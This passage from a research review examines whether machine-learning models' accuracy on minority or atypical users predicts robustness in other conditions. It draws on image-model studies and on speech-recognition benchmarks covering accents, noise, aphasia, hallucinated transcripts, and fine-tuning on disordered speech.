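Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy on the Curve*, directly studied how models' performance on majority groups relates to their performance on minority groups. For each of six image datasets, they trained 500 models, one for each combination of five designs, five learning rates (how far each training step adjusts the model), five batch sizes (how many examples each step uses) and four training lengths. They tested every model on the majority and the minority separately.

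In the main illustration, 90% of the training data come from the majority and 10% from the minority, while the new test data are split evenly. The proportions in the actual datasets varied. One had 67% photographs and 33% cartoons, and another had 83% product pictures and 17% clip art. In both, the style of the picture was unrelated to the right answer. Three other datasets contained a deliberate spurious correlation. In one, 88% of the cats were indoors and 88% of the dogs outdoors, and indoor pictures served as the majority group.

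Across models, majority and minority accuracy formed a narrow curve when plotted against each other, which Liang and colleagues call a "moon shape". Without a spurious correlation in the data, the curve bent only slightly, and the probit scale straightened it, as Miller and colleagues' work would suggest. With a spurious correlation, the curve stayed bent even on that scale, and it had a turning point. On one side of that point, models with higher majority accuracy had consistently lower minority accuracy, and on the other side both rose together.

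To check why the curve bends, Liang and colleagues took 10,000 pictures of planes, birds, cars and horses and asked models whether each subject moves by air or by land. They kept the numbers of air and land pictures fixed, as well as the numbers of vehicles and animals, and changed only how strongly being a vehicle correlated with moving by air. The curve bent more as this spurious correlation got stronger, which is good evidence that it caused the bend.

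Their theory shows how majority and minority accuracy can move in opposite directions. It assumes that, once the animal is known, the setting does not affect the model's input. The accuracy gap between settings is then proportional to the product of the strength of the link between animal and setting and the difference between the model's accuracy on cats and on dogs. For example, with equal numbers of cats and dogs and the 88% split, a model that recognises 95% of cats and 75% of dogs scores 92.6% indoors, where most animals are cats, and 77.4% outdoors. If the model is changed to answer "cat" more readily, so that it recognises 98% of cats but only 60% of dogs, indoor accuracy rises to 93.4% and outdoor accuracy falls to 64.6%.

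A developer who looked only at indoor scores would count this as progress. The model in the example doesn't use the background, but real models may also learn to associate sofas with cats, which would be another way to raise their indoor scores and lower their outdoor scores.

The curve appeared at every stage of training, in models trained from scratch and in models first trained on ImageNet, and with three methods designed to cope with distribution shifts. It also appeared in a test with three picture styles that each contributed the same number of training images, so a group need not be rare for its accuracy to follow a curve. But many of the 500 models had trained only briefly or with poorly chosen settings, and developers would discard them. A tight curve across good and bad models doesn't guarantee a useful forecast among the few good ones that a buyer would consider.

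Liang and colleagues also found that spurious correlations distort a popular method for predicting accuracy without labelled data. The method uses how often pairs of models give the same answer. Models that rely on the same spurious pattern make the same mistakes, so they agree more often than their accuracy justifies, and the method overestimates accuracy.

Scoring the groups separately, as Liang and colleagues did, also avoids a statistical problem. Scores on two tests that contain the same groups in different proportions will correlate partly because both include accuracy on those groups. Suppose one test has 90% majority users and 10% minority users, the other is split evenly, and majority and minority accuracy are unrelated across models and vary equally. By the mixture formula, the two test scores still have a correlation of 0.78, because majority accuracy makes up a large share of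 both. Even if the groups had a correlation of −0.3, so that models better for one tended to be worse for the other, the test scores would have a correlation of 0.68. A high correlation between a standard test and a "diverse" one that includes the same typical users is therefore weak evidence about performance on the atypical users.

### Equal on the ordinary test, different elsewhere

Comparing models with the same ordinary accuracy is another way to find out what that accuracy doesn't predict. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained the same model repeatedly, changing little more than the random numbers that start the process. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-back data but behave differently elsewhere. The training data then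 don't determine which of these models a developer gets.

Fifty copies of one image model averaged 75.9% accuracy on ImageNet, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated pictures, the standard deviation was 2.4 points. A copy's ImageNet score did not reliably predict its score on any corruption tested, nor did its score on one corruption reliably predict its score on another. Thirty copies of a larger model, pretrained on 300 million images, also showed no clear relation between these scores. ObjectNet was a partial exception, as its scores had a rank correlation with ImageNet scores of 0.22 for the smaller model and 0.47 for the larger.

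The language experiment shows in more detail how stress tests relate to one another. D'Amour and colleagues trained five copies of BERT, an early language model, and fine-tuned each one 20 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All 100 versions scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on the main test. The researchers then ran stress tests with spelling mistakes, added meaningless phrases, numerical reasoning and other difficulties. One of these, HANS, detects models that treat one sentence as following from another just because the two share many words.

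| Scores compared across 100 versions of BERT | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Spelling mistakes in familiar genres of text, and in unfamiliar genres | 0.8 |
| Negation test and word-overlap test | 0.4 to 0.5 |
| Spelling mistakes and numerical reasoning | 0.2 to 0.3 |
| Spelling mistakes and antonyms | 0.0 to 0.2 |
| HANS and any other stress test | −0.1 to 0.2 |

Across models, scores on two versions of the same difficulty were closely correlated, but scores on different difficulties were often only weakly related. If this pattern extends to people, a model's score on some users who misspell words predicts its score on other users who misspell words, but predicts much less well how it will do on users who phrase things unusually.

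D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 genetic predictors of pressure inside the eye, each using a different selection from clusters of closely related genetic variants. The predictors did about equally well on the mostly British population that supplied the training data, but their performance varied far more on people the researchers classed as "non-British". The rank correlation between performance on the two groups was only 0.135, so choosing the best predictor for the majority would have given little assurance about how well it worked for the minority.

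D'Amour and colleagues also trained ten copies of a model that identifies skin conditions. Accuracy on some skin types varied more between copies than overall accuracy did, although for all but one type the extra variation could easily have been due to chance. A company could run the same training procedure twice and get one copy that looks fairer than the other. They conclude that a stress-test result applies to an individual trained model and is weak evidence about its design or training method.

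This is strong evidence that equal ordinary scores don't imply equal robustness, but weaker evidence against the prediction claim as buyers would use it. The copies differed mostly by luck, whereas competing products differ in size, design and training data, which could affect several scores at once. Random error in the test scores also pulls correlations across near-identical models towards zero, but it can't explain all the differences between the copies. On ObjectNet, for example, the copies of both image models differed by more than chance would produce.

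### What moves many scores at once

Model size is one possible common cause. *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (Pham, Chan and colleagues, 2021) compared small and large versions of several image and language models. Among models first trained on a large general dataset, bigger ones had higher worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and on MultiNLI, the sentence task that D'Amour and colleagues also used. On two CelebA tasks, size made no clear difference. For models trained from scratch, extra size neither helped nor hurt worst-group accuracy.

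Model size and general pretraining together can therefore raise accuracy on minority groups along with everything else, at least on some tasks. Performance on atypical users could then predict general robustness simply because some models are more capable overall. *Is Large-scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* describes a similar doubt about methods for handling unfamiliar data. Benchmark scores for these methods have risen dramatically, but it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the methods and how much from stronger pretrained models.

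Language models show a common factor even more clearly. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, 2024) analysed about 100 publicly available models and found that a small number of underlying capabilities accounted for their performance on many tests. Scores on simple benchmarks could also predict how well models such as GPT-4 would work as agents, which carry out tasks in several steps. If a few capabilities raise almost every score, nearly any hard test will predict nearly any other across models of very different strength. A test with atypical users would then predict other scores, but a chemistry exam might too.

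Other causes act on one group alone, so whether two groups' scores move together depends on what varies between the models. *Scaling Laws for Multilingual Language Models* (2024) reports on more than 100 models trained on 23 languages from five language families. A model's loss on each family, a measure of how badly it predicts text, depended on the model's size, the total amount of data and that family's share of the data. How the other families divided the rest made little difference. A bigger model would therefore do better on every family, which would create a positive correlation between them. But with size and total data fixed, a larger share for one family leaves less for the others, and the correlation could turn negative.

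Compressing a model can lower its scores on atypical and corrupted inputs together. Developers often compress a finished model by deleting some of its internal numbers or storing them less precisely, so that it runs faster or fits on a phone. Hooker and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, found that compressed image models could keep nearly the same overall accuracy while getting disproportionately worse on rare and atypical images. Compression also made the models more sensitive to corrupted images.

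This is one of the better cases for the stress-test idea. General ability, as measured by average accuracy, hardly changes, so it can't explain why both kinds of score fall. A developer deciding how far to compress a model could treat a drop on rare examples as a sign that the model may also do worse on corrupted images, which average accuracy would not show. But this applies to versions of one model that differ in compression. It is no reason to expect that a rival company's model with a better score on rare examples will also handle corruption better.

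### Separating general ability from a specific link

Since general ability raises most scores, a raw correlation between atypical users and another condition can't show whether the two have anything else in common. A partial correlation helps by asking how closely two scores are related among models with the same ordinary accuracy. Call the score on atypical users *x*, the score in another condition *y* and average accuracy *z*. If *r*ₓᵧ is the correlation between *x* and *y*, and so on for the other pairs, the partial correlation is

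(*r*ₓᵧ − *r*ₓ𝓏 × *r*ᵧ𝓏) / √((1 − *r*ₓ𝓏²)(1 − *r*ᵧ𝓏²))

The product subtracted in the numerator is the correlation that *x* and *y* would have if they were related only through average accuracy. The denominator rescales the result to account for the variation that average accuracy explains.

In a hypothetical test of many speech recognisers, accuracy on people who stutter has a correlation of 0.80 with accuracy in traffic noise. This supports the prediction claim less than it appears to, because average accuracy accounts for most of the correlation. Average accuracy has a correlation of 0.90 with accuracy on stuttered speech and 0.85 with accuracy in noise. Those two relationships alone would produce a correlation of 0.90 × 0.85 = 0.765 between the stuttering and noise scores. The partial correlation, which controls for average accuracy, is (0.80 − 0.765) / √((1 − 0.90²)(1 − 0.85²)), or about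 0.15. Among recognisers with the same average accuracy, the stuttering score would explain only about 2% of the variation in the noise score.

The raw correlation of 0.80 would still be useful. A buyer who had only the stuttering scores could use them to choose a recogniser for a noisy street, and would usually choose well. But average accuracy would predict slightly better and is far easier to measure. The partial correlation tests the more interesting claim that performance on atypical users provides information about robustness that ordinary tests miss.

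Controls of this kind can change a conclusion. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) examines which pairs of language models tend to fail together. On two of three measures of correlated failure, pairs whose outputs differed more in meaning had less correlated failures. None of the three showed this link after controlling for the models' capability and for a second measure of diversity, which estimates how much the processes behind their outputs differ. Greater diversity on this second measure still predicted less correlated failure after adjusting for capability.

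It is safer to calculate *z* only from typical users in ordinary conditions. If *z* also includes the atypical users and the other condition, holding it fixed means that a gain on one must come with a loss somewhere else, which can create a spurious negative correlation. A noisy measurement of *z* has the opposite effect, because controlling for it removes only part of the influence of general ability and leaves a partial correlation that looks like a specific link. The formula also assumes linear relations, so if both scores follow the kind of curve that Liang and colleagues found, the shared bend can look like a specific link too.

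A reliable answer requires many models. With 20 recognisers, the 95% confidence interval around a partial correlation of 0.15 runs from about −0.32 to 0.57, which is compatible with a substantial link, no link or a modest trade-off. With 200, it runs from about 0.01 to 0.29. Both intervals assume the models are independent, but many commercial systems are variants of a few common ones.

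## Speech recognition: whether unusual speakers reveal how systems handle noise and other conditions

An image model's accuracy on familiar pictures often predicts its accuracy on new ones. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Speech Command Recognition Models to Noise* (2025) noted that there was little evidence for or against a similar link in audio models. Several benchmarks from 2026 test the same speech recognisers, or agents built on them, with unusual speakers and in difficult acoustic conditions. Their results allow a rough check of whether performance with unusual speakers predicts performance in those conditions.

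### What changes in the sound and in the words

Many speech recognisers first measure the energy at each frequency in short, successive slices of a recording. An encoder extracts speech sounds from these measurements, and a decoder predicts words from the encoder's output and the words it has already produced. Unusual speakers and bad acoustics can cause errors in either part.

| Condition | Sound | Words |
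|---|---|---|
| Background noise | Extra sound covers quiet consonants | No change |
| Echo | Delayed copies of each sound run into the next | No change |
| Telephone line | High frequencies, which help to separate "s" from "f", are missing | No change |
| Overlapping talk | A second voice made of the same kinds of sounds | Extra words that don't belong in the transcript |
| Accent | Different vowels, consonants and stress | Usually little change |
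| Child speech | Higher pitch, irregular rhythm | False starts, unusual grammar |
| Elderly speech | Weaker, breathier or shakier voice | Usually little change |
| Dysarthria (poor control of the speech muscles) | Slurred consonants, uneven loudness | Usually little change |
| Stuttering | Repeated or stretched sounds, blocks | Repeated words and parts of words |
| Aphasia (a language disorder, often after a stroke) | Long pauses | Missing or wrong words |

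Some of these failures could share a cause. A weak voice in a quiet room and a strong voice in a busy café both give the encoder faint consonants, so a recogniser that handles one might handle the other. Similarly, the long pauses of someone with aphasia resemble the silence when a caller stops to look for a card number.

Accents can cause errors even when the recording is clear. Many multilingual recognisers start by identifying the language, and an accent can make them choose the wrong one. *LID Models are Actually Accent Classifiers* (2025) found that when a language identifier misclassified Dutch-accented English, it labelled the speech as Dutch 82.6% of the time. A recogniser that filtered out background noise perfectly could still make this mistake.

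### Whether the same systems do best on both

Unusual speakers expose failures that standard tests miss. *A Nepali-Accented English Evaluation Dataset for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) reports that models with a word error rate of 2–3% on LibriSpeech, a standard set of audiobook recordings, had a rate of about 38% on Nepali-accented English. But 24 of the 57 speakers recorded in mild noise, so accent may not explain the whole difference.

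In *Back to Basics*, Tay, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested seven speech recognisers, including Whisper, GPT-4o Transcribe and Gemini 3 Pro. They degraded recordings in four languages with echo, distance from the microphone, telephone lines, bursts of noise between fragments of speech, and clipping, the distortion from recording too loudly. They also tested the recognisers on accented speakers, children and older adults in English and Mandarin. Human listeners made errors on only 4.7% of the benchmark, so most of the speech was intelligible.

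The rank correlations below are calculated from the scores Tay and colleagues published for each system. Each correlation compares an error rate with the system's mean error rate on disturbed recordings of read sentences, counting the two kinds of telephone line separately. Mandarin error rates count characters instead of words.

| Error rate compared with the mean under disturbance | English | Mandarin |
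|---|---|---|
| Accented speakers | 0.54 | −0.32 |
| Children | 0.32 | −0.07 |
| Older adults | 0.36 | 0.00 |
| The same read sentences, undisturbed | 0.91 | 0.93 |

With seven systems, a rank correlation must reach about 0.79 to be unlikely to arise by chance, and none of the speaker groups comes close. The ordinary score predicted performance under disturbance much better, although it had the advantage of using the same sentences and voices as the disturbed test. Controlling for the ordinary score changes the English accent correlation from 0.54 to a partial correlation of −0.51, with a 95% interval of roughly −0.94 to 0.51. These data therefore show no sign of a useful link, but they can't rule one out.

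For some systems, a forecast from one condition to another could be badly wrong. Scribe V1 had the lowest WER on accented English (2.2%) but the highest when bursts of noise interrupted the read English sentences (11.3%). Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest mean error rate on disturbed Mandarin but the highest on regional Mandarin accents, at 62.5%. Qwen2-Audio's error rate on those accents was 7.5%, which Tay and colleagues attribute to its probably broader Chinese training data. But on Korean speakers far from the microphone, Qwen2-Audio's error rate was 57.0% and Gemini 3 Pro's was 4.4%.

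The speaker groups are an imperfect test of the claim. The "accented" English speakers include Canadians and Australians, and the "older" ones start at 50. The Mandarin scores also depend on how the tester words the instruction. Across ten rewordings, Gemini 2.5 Pro's error rate on accented Mandarin had a standard deviation of 13.7 points, so another wording could have changed the ranking.

The effects of acoustic disturbances are no more uniform than those of unusual speakers. A GSM mobile phone line added 3 points to the average error rate for English conversation and 28 points for Korean conversation. Distance from the microphone added 6 points for English conversation and 12 for read English. The type of telephone line also mattered for Qwen2-Audio, whose word error rate on read English was 8.8% over GSM and 48.3% over G.711, a landline standard.

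Ayllon, Baird and colleagues (2026) found somewhat more support for the claim in *RW-Voice-EQ Bench*, which tested 40 recognisers on four sets of English recordings. ElevenLabs Scribe came first on accents, emotional speech and background sound, and Qwen3-ASR came first on conversation. A buyer who chose the best system for accents would therefore also have got the best one for noise, although general ability could explain both results.

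In these tests, speech was much harder to transcribe over background noise such as crowd chatter (median WER 20.45%) than over music (4.84%). Typical speakers could also become harder to transcribe when their emotion changed, even with the same accent and surroundings. Scribe's WER was 7.81% on excited or laughing speech and 4.15% on speech with intense negative emotions such as anger.

Tests that add disturbances to public recordings may also make ordinary scores look like better predictors of robustness than they are. Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models*, found that leading open recognisers reproduced mistakes in the reference transcripts of public benchmarks even when the audio contradicted them. Several models still did so after the researchers added noise or echo. Tay and colleagues used different recordings, but the same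 problem could affect their results.

### From transcripts to completed tasks

Haq, Rudovic and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Accent Gap*, tested how recognition errors affect a spoken banking assistant. They recorded 90 people asking questions about their spending and kept 2,919 recordings. The speakers were Scottish, Southern English, from elsewhere in Britain and Northern Ireland, or from other countries. The researchers compared eleven recogniser configurations on the clean recordings and on artificially degraded copies:

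| Condition | Average WER |
|---|---|
| Clean | 6.0% |
| Echo | 9.8% |
| Noise | 11.8% |
| Telephone line | 12.9% |
| Overlapping voices | 20.0% |
| Combined faults in the device and connection, with a quieter speaker | 28.6% |

Accent mattered much less than these conditions for most systems. Averaged over all the conditions, the gap between the best- and worst-served accent groups was between 1.5 and 3.3 points in ten of the eleven configurations. Eight configurations had a lower WER for Scottish speakers than for Southern English speakers, so Scottish accents were not an especially hard test for them.

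The exception was Qwen3-ASR when it processed audio in one-second chunks to imitate live transcription. Its WER was 22.2% for Scottish speakers and 12.9% for Southern English ones. With whole recordings, its WER for the Scottish speakers was 11.4%, so the accent alone did not cause the high error rate. The rank correlation between the Scottish and Southern English scores, calculated from the published table, is 0.51 across all eleven configurations and 0.90 without this one.

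The chunked version also had the worst WER in the study, 49.8%, with overlapping voices. The stress-test idea predicts this kind of coincidence, because a Scottish tester could have drawn attention to a configuration that also handled overlapping voices badly. But this is only one configuration, and Haq and colleagues do not establish that the two failures had the same cause.

The assistant sometimes worked despite a high WER. A language model turned each transcript into a structured request with five fields, such as the time period and the filter. Exact match (EM) is the share of requests with all five fields correct. Across systems, WER and EM had a correlation of −0.93, so recognisers with fewer errors usually led to more correct requests. For Scottish speakers the correlation was only −0.29, largely because of the chunked system. Even with overlapping voices and a WER of 49.8%, that system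 had an EM of 67%, since most of its errors were filler and its transcripts kept the important words.

Small transcription errors could do more damage. Some systems transcribed "60 days" as "sixteen" or "six", and the assistant then calculated the customer's spending over the wrong period without warning. A developer who wants to know whether an assistant works for unusual speakers should therefore check whether it completed the task correctly, as well as checking the transcript.

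*EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 voice agents on calls about flights, human resources and IT support. The callers were language models with synthetic voices, and the benchmark can vary their accent, personality, speaking style and surroundings separately. It compared the agents under a French accent, coffee-shop noise and the two combined, using 90 scenarios with three attempts at each.

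Seven of the agents were cascades, which transcribe the caller's speech, pass the text to a language model and convert the reply back into speech. On average, the accent and noise each lowered their task completion by 10 percentage points, and the combination lowered it by 19. Three speech-to-speech agents, which process audio directly, showed no statistically significant loss of accuracy with the accent. Their task completion fell by 4 points in noise and by no more than 5 with both.

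Among the speech studies, this result best supports the claim that performance on atypical users predicts general robustness. The type of agent that lost accuracy with an accent also lost more accuracy in noise. A plausible shared cause is that a cascade's language model receives only the transcript, so it can't recover a confirmation code that the recogniser got wrong. Across the cascades, accuracy in transcribing key details such as names and codes correlated at 0.93 with task completion.

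The comparison has important limits, because a buyer can find out whether an agent is a cascade without testing unusual speakers, and robustness varied widely among the cascades. Testing with the accent also did not reveal every weakness of the speech-to-speech agents. In noise, the share of their conversations that met the benchmark's standard for timing, brevity and progress fell by 16 percentage points.

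The only French-accented voice came from a different synthetic speaker than the baseline, so part of the accent effect may come from the voice rather than the accent. Synthetic speech can also be easier to recognize than real speech. Tay and colleagues found that Whisper had a word error rate of 3.7% on synthetic child speech and 21.7% on real children saying the same things.

### Whether disturbances hurt unusual speakers most

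Unusual speakers could still give early warning within a single system if their transcripts get worse fastest as conditions worsen. In *ACES*, Parekh (2026) tested a version of this idea on Wav2Vec2, an older recogniser, using 100 recordings from each of seven accent groups.

The model represents sound as long lists of numbers, each a point in a space with many dimensions. Parekh found eight directions in this space that together identified a speaker's accent with 96.3% accuracy. He then calculated inaudibly small changes to the recordings that would both increase errors and push the model's representation along those directions. For comparison, he did the same with eight random directions.

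The changes along accent directions widened the WER gap between the best- and worst-served accents from 21.3 to 31.8 points. Changes along random directions widened it almost as much, to 30.9, so most of the widening had little to do with accent directions in particular. The extra 0.9 points probably do reflect a real weakness, since six of the seven accents did worse with the accent directions than with the random ones, and the difference disappeared when Parekh shuffled the accent labels.

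A group's ordinary word error rate (WER) did not reliably predict how much the disturbance would raise it. WER rose by 5.1 points for US speakers, who started at 19.4%, and by 15.6 points for Indian speakers, who started at 40.7%. Welsh speakers started almost as high as Indian speakers, at 39.4%, but their WER rose by only 7.4 points.

Parekh also tried to reduce the gap by weakening the accent directions inside the model. This slightly increased both the average WER and the gap on clean recordings. He suggests that the model uses some of the same features to distinguish accents and to distinguish speech sounds, so removing them makes words harder to recognise.

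These changes were deliberate attacks, unlike ordinary noise. *PAREDA* (2026) used a more natural disturbance, playing conversations between researchers at 1.5 times normal speed. The WER of OpenAI's Whisper service rose from about 18% to 26% on Australian speech and from 10% to 15% on Indian speech. The increase in percentage points was larger for Australian speech, which had more errors to begin with, but errors rose by roughly half in both groups.

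### Invented text after long pauses

The clearest support for the detection claim comes from people with aphasia. For *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) ran more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank, a research collection, through the speech recogniser Whisper. They found that it sometimes added text nobody had spoken, and that this disproportionately affected people whose recordings contained long stretches without speech. According to the summary in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026), about 1% of transcripts contained entire invented phrases or sentences, and 38% of these inventions were explicitly harmful.

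In one example from Koenecke (2024), a speaker describes a boy about to take an umbrella, and Whisper's transcript adds a "terror knife" and the killing of a number of people. A plausible explanation is that the decoder gets almost no evidence from the sound during a pause, so it continues with words likely to follow the previous ones.

*Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) found that adding silence or other non-speech sound to ordinary recordings could trigger invented text, just as pauses in the speech of people with aphasia can. Invented text was noticeably more common in files longer than 30 seconds, the length of the segments that Whisper processes. Also laying noise over the speech made it only slightly more common. According to *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026), Whisper large-v3 produced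 text for 40.3% of the recordings without any speech in an earlier test.

Tay and colleagues tested other systems for this fault by inserting three or five bursts of noise between fragments of speech. Each burst lasted 0.2 or 0.4 seconds, for at most two seconds in total. In conversational recordings, the average error rate rose from 19.9% to 87.6% in English, from 14.6% to 24.9% in Mandarin and from 19.7% to 138.7% in Japanese. The Japanese transcripts must have contained a lot of added text, though a few very long ones may account for much of it. In read English, the rate rose only from 4.1% to 6.7%, so a test with fluent readers would have made the problem look minor.

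Recognisers released in 2025 were also affected. Gemini 3 Pro had an average error rate of 3.8% on clean read speech across the four languages, but 61.2% on conversations with noise bursts. Very short utterances caused a related problem. Tay and colleagues found that, depending on the system, 20.5% to 38.5% of transcripts of short English utterances contained invented content. Whisper, the oldest of the well-known systems tested, had the second-lowest rate. Developers also train other recognisers on Whisper's transcripts, which can pass on the fault. *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies* (Mei, Choi and colleagues, 2026) calls for audits that involve the affected communities and keep up with these rapidly changing products.

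Research on speakers with aphasia helped to reveal that speech recognition systems invent text, a problem that also affects other speakers, but how often a system does this is a poor guide to how well it handles noise. In *REMORA* (2026), a test of a voice-operated memory assistant, almost all the errors caused by noise were wrong words, and few were added words. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) cut invented text on non-speech recordings by more than 80% without making speech recognition less accurate, which suggests that the tendency to invent text is largely separate from general transcription ability.

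A modified version of Whisper did well on aphasic speech but poorly in noise. *CrisperWhisper* (2024) reports that this version, designed to transcribe pauses and hesitations faithfully, invented no harmful text on the AphasiaBank recordings that Koenecke and colleagues had identified, although it got stuck in repetitive loops on ten of them. When Ayllon and colleagues tested it with background noise, its WER was 57.2%, which was almost three times the median and one of the worst results.

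## Speech recognition: what happens when disordered speech is added to training

If the training claim is right, training a recogniser on recordings of atypical speakers will also improve it for other people and in other conditions. Most studies of disordered speech can't test this, because the researchers measure performance only on the speakers they are trying to help. In *Towards a Single ASR Model That Generalizes to Disordered Speech*, Tobin, Tomanek and Venugopalan (2024) also measured a Google recogniser's performance on typical speakers, before and after adding disordered speech to its training data.

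### Google's experiment

The recogniser was a two-billion-parameter version of Google's Universal Speech Model. It is trained first on untranscribed audio, then on about 100,000 hours of transcribed recordings. Tobin and colleagues repeated the second stage with an extra 1,158 hours from 1,246 speakers in Project Euphonia, Google's collection of recordings of people with speech disorders repeating short phrases, such as commands for home devices.

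The test used 5,699 recordings from another 199 people in the collection. Speech-language pathologists had rated the severity of each person's disorder. No speaker or phrase in the test also appeared in the training data, so the recogniser could not score well by memorising phrases. The researchers had to discard about 18% of the collection to ensure this.

They also varied the sampling weight of the new recordings, which controls how often training draws on them. They kept the weights of the existing datasets, gave the new one a weight between 0 and 10, and rescaled all the weights to add up to 1. If the existing weights added up to 1 before rescaling, a weight of 0.1 means that about 9% of the training examples were new recordings, a weight of 1 means half, and a weight of 10 means about 91%.

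The table gives the WER in percent. The last three columns are tests of typical speech, two of them from LibriSpeech, the audiobook collection.

| Weight | Mild disorder | Moderate | Severe | US English | LibriSpeech-Clean | LibriSpeech-Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.7 | 29.5 | 48.1 | 13.5 | 2.4 | 4.6 |
| 0.001 | 9.7 | 26.5 | 44.5 | 13.5 | 2.4 | 4.5 |
| 0.01 | 8.2 | 21.9 | 35.2 | 13.5 | 2.4 | 4.5 |
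| 0.1 | 7.3 | 19.6 | 31.3 | 13.5 | 2.4 | 4.6 |
| 1 | 10.3 | 23.1 | 33.8 | 13.5 | 2.4 | 4.6 |
| 10 | 15.1 | 29.8 | 42.6 | 13.6 | 2.6 | 4.8 |

At a weight of 0.1, errors fell by about a third at every level of severity. Accuracy did not measurably drop for typical speakers or for speakers of the 18 other languages in the test, whose average WER stayed at 19.4%. This is good evidence that a company can serve people with speech disorders much better with almost no loss of accuracy for its other customers.

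Adding disordered speech improved recognition of typical speech only on LibriSpeech-Other, where the WER fell from 4.6% to 4.5% at the two lowest weights for disordered speech. Tobin and colleagues suggest that this shows "a positive impact on noisier test sets". But the change is about one word in a thousand, which could be due to chance or rounding, and it disappeared at the weight that worked best for disordered speech, so it is not evidence that typical speakers benefit. LibriSpeech-Other is also a weak test of noise, because it consists of audiobook readers whose speech was relatively hard for an earlier recogniser to transcribe.

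Too much disordered speech in the training mixture hurt people with speech disorders before it hurt anyone else. When its weight rose from 0.1 to 1, the WER for mild disorders went from 7.3% back up to 10.3%, while the WER for typical speech did not change. At a weight of 10, the WER for mild disorders was higher than if Google had added no disordered speech at all, plausibly because the recogniser had trained on the same short phrases so often that it became worse at transcribing other phrases. Typical scores did not worsen until the weight reached 10, so a developer who tracked only those scores would have missed the earlier harm.

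### Why recognisers forget

Fine-tuning a recogniser on disordered speech alone can make it worse at recognising typical speech, because training no longer corrects errors on typical speech. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Mixing in the original data limits it, because training then corrects those errors too.

A model with one adjustable number, θ, shows why a small share of new data can be such a good bargain. Suppose the error on typical speech is θ², which is lowest at 0, and the error on disordered speech is (1 − θ)², which is lowest at 1. Training with a share *w* of disordered speech minimises

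(1 − *w*)θ² + *w*(1 − θ)²

and the minimum is at θ = *w*. Fine-tuning on disordered speech alone takes θ from 0 all the way to 1. With a share of 9%, θ stops at 0.09. Disordered speech then gets about 17% of the possible improvement, while typical speech suffers only 0.8% of the possible damage. Real recognisers have far more numbers to adjust and can often fit both kinds of speech better than this. The toy model also leaves out overfitting, which probably caused the poor results at Google's highest weights.

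In a second Google experiment, *Speech Recognition with LLMs Adapted to Disordered Speech Using Reinforcement Learning*, Nagpal, Venugopalan and colleagues (2025) taught a small language model called Gemma to transcribe audio. After training on LibriSpeech alone, its WER was 70.9% on the Euphonia test and 17.1% on LibriSpeech. With a mixture of 30% Euphonia and 70% LibriSpeech, the figures were 50.4% and 17.2%, so recognition of disordered speech again improved with almost no loss on LibriSpeech.

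The researchers then continued training on disordered speech alone, which raised the WER to 57.1% on Euphonia and 22.9% on LibriSpeech. They also tried reinforcement learning on disordered speech, rewarding the model for transcripts with fewer errors. This cut the WER on Euphonia to 41.0%, the lowest of any version, but raised the WER on LibriSpeech by three points, to 20.2%. None of these versions was a good recogniser by current standards, so the size of the effects may not carry over to better ones.

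Fine-tuning for a dialect can do far more damage. For *Spaiche*, Sicard, Gillioz and Pyszkowski (2023) fine-tuned two recognisers, Whisper and XLS-R, on Swiss German. Whisper's WER fell from 36.8% to 21.2% on one Swiss German test but rose from 10.5% to 16.6% on standard German. XLS-R's WER on standard German rose from 10.2% to 47.9%. Sicard and colleagues blamed these increases on forgetting and suggested training on all the datasets together. *Subtitle-Aligned Fine-Tuning of Whisper for Swiss German ASR* (2026) compares sequential and combined training on Swiss German sources. Adding sources one after another made an earlier result worse, while shuffling them all together gave a WER of 25.64%, almost equal to the best result of 25.60%.

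Including typical speech does not always prevent the damage, as de Groot, Patel and colleagues found in *Objective and Subjective Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Speech Enhancement for Dysarthric Speech* (2025). They fine-tuned Whisper separately on two collections, UASpeech and TORGO, that contain both typical and dysarthric speakers. They measured the character error rate (CER), which works like the WER but counts characters:

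| Collection | Typical speech, before and after | Dysarthric speech, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| UASpeech | 9.3% → 25.9% | 165.2% → 43.0% |
| TORGO | 5.3% → 5.2% | 39.1% → 19.3% |

The UASpeech training data had about twice as much dysarthric speech as typical speech, while the TORGO data had about half as much. This fits the idea that the ratio matters. But UASpeech also consists entirely of single words, while TORGO includes sentences, and the researchers trained for six times as many steps on UASpeech. Any of these differences could explain why recognition of typical speech got worse in only one case.

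Developers outside the company that built a recogniser often don't have its original training data, so they can't mix it in. Plantinga, Yoo and Dhir (2023), in *Continual Learning for End-to-End ASR by Averaging Domain Experts*, tried to get around this by fine-tuning three copies of a recogniser on different collections, then averaging the copies' internal numbers to make a single model. The copy fine-tuned on interviews with speakers of African American English cut the WER on such interviews from 28.6% to 15.6%, but its WER on LibriSpeech-Other rose from 4.5% to 6.7%. The averaged model scored 18.2% and 4.9%, so it kept most of the gain and avoided most of the forgetting.

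Developers can also limit how much of the model they change, though a model that forgets less this way may also learn less. *Continual Adaptation for Pacific Indigenous Speech Recognition* (2026) adapted a recogniser to languages including Lelepa. Changing only the decoder gave a WER of 18.3% on English and a CER of 34.7% on Lelepa. Changing only the encoder made English much worse (31.3%) and Lelepa somewhat better (29.9%). LoRA, a popular method that keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones, caused less forgetting than fine-tuning the whole model. But for one speaker in *Adapting Foundation ASR Models to Dysarthric Speech* (2026), LoRA produced between 15% and 39% more errors than fine-tuning the whole model on the same data.

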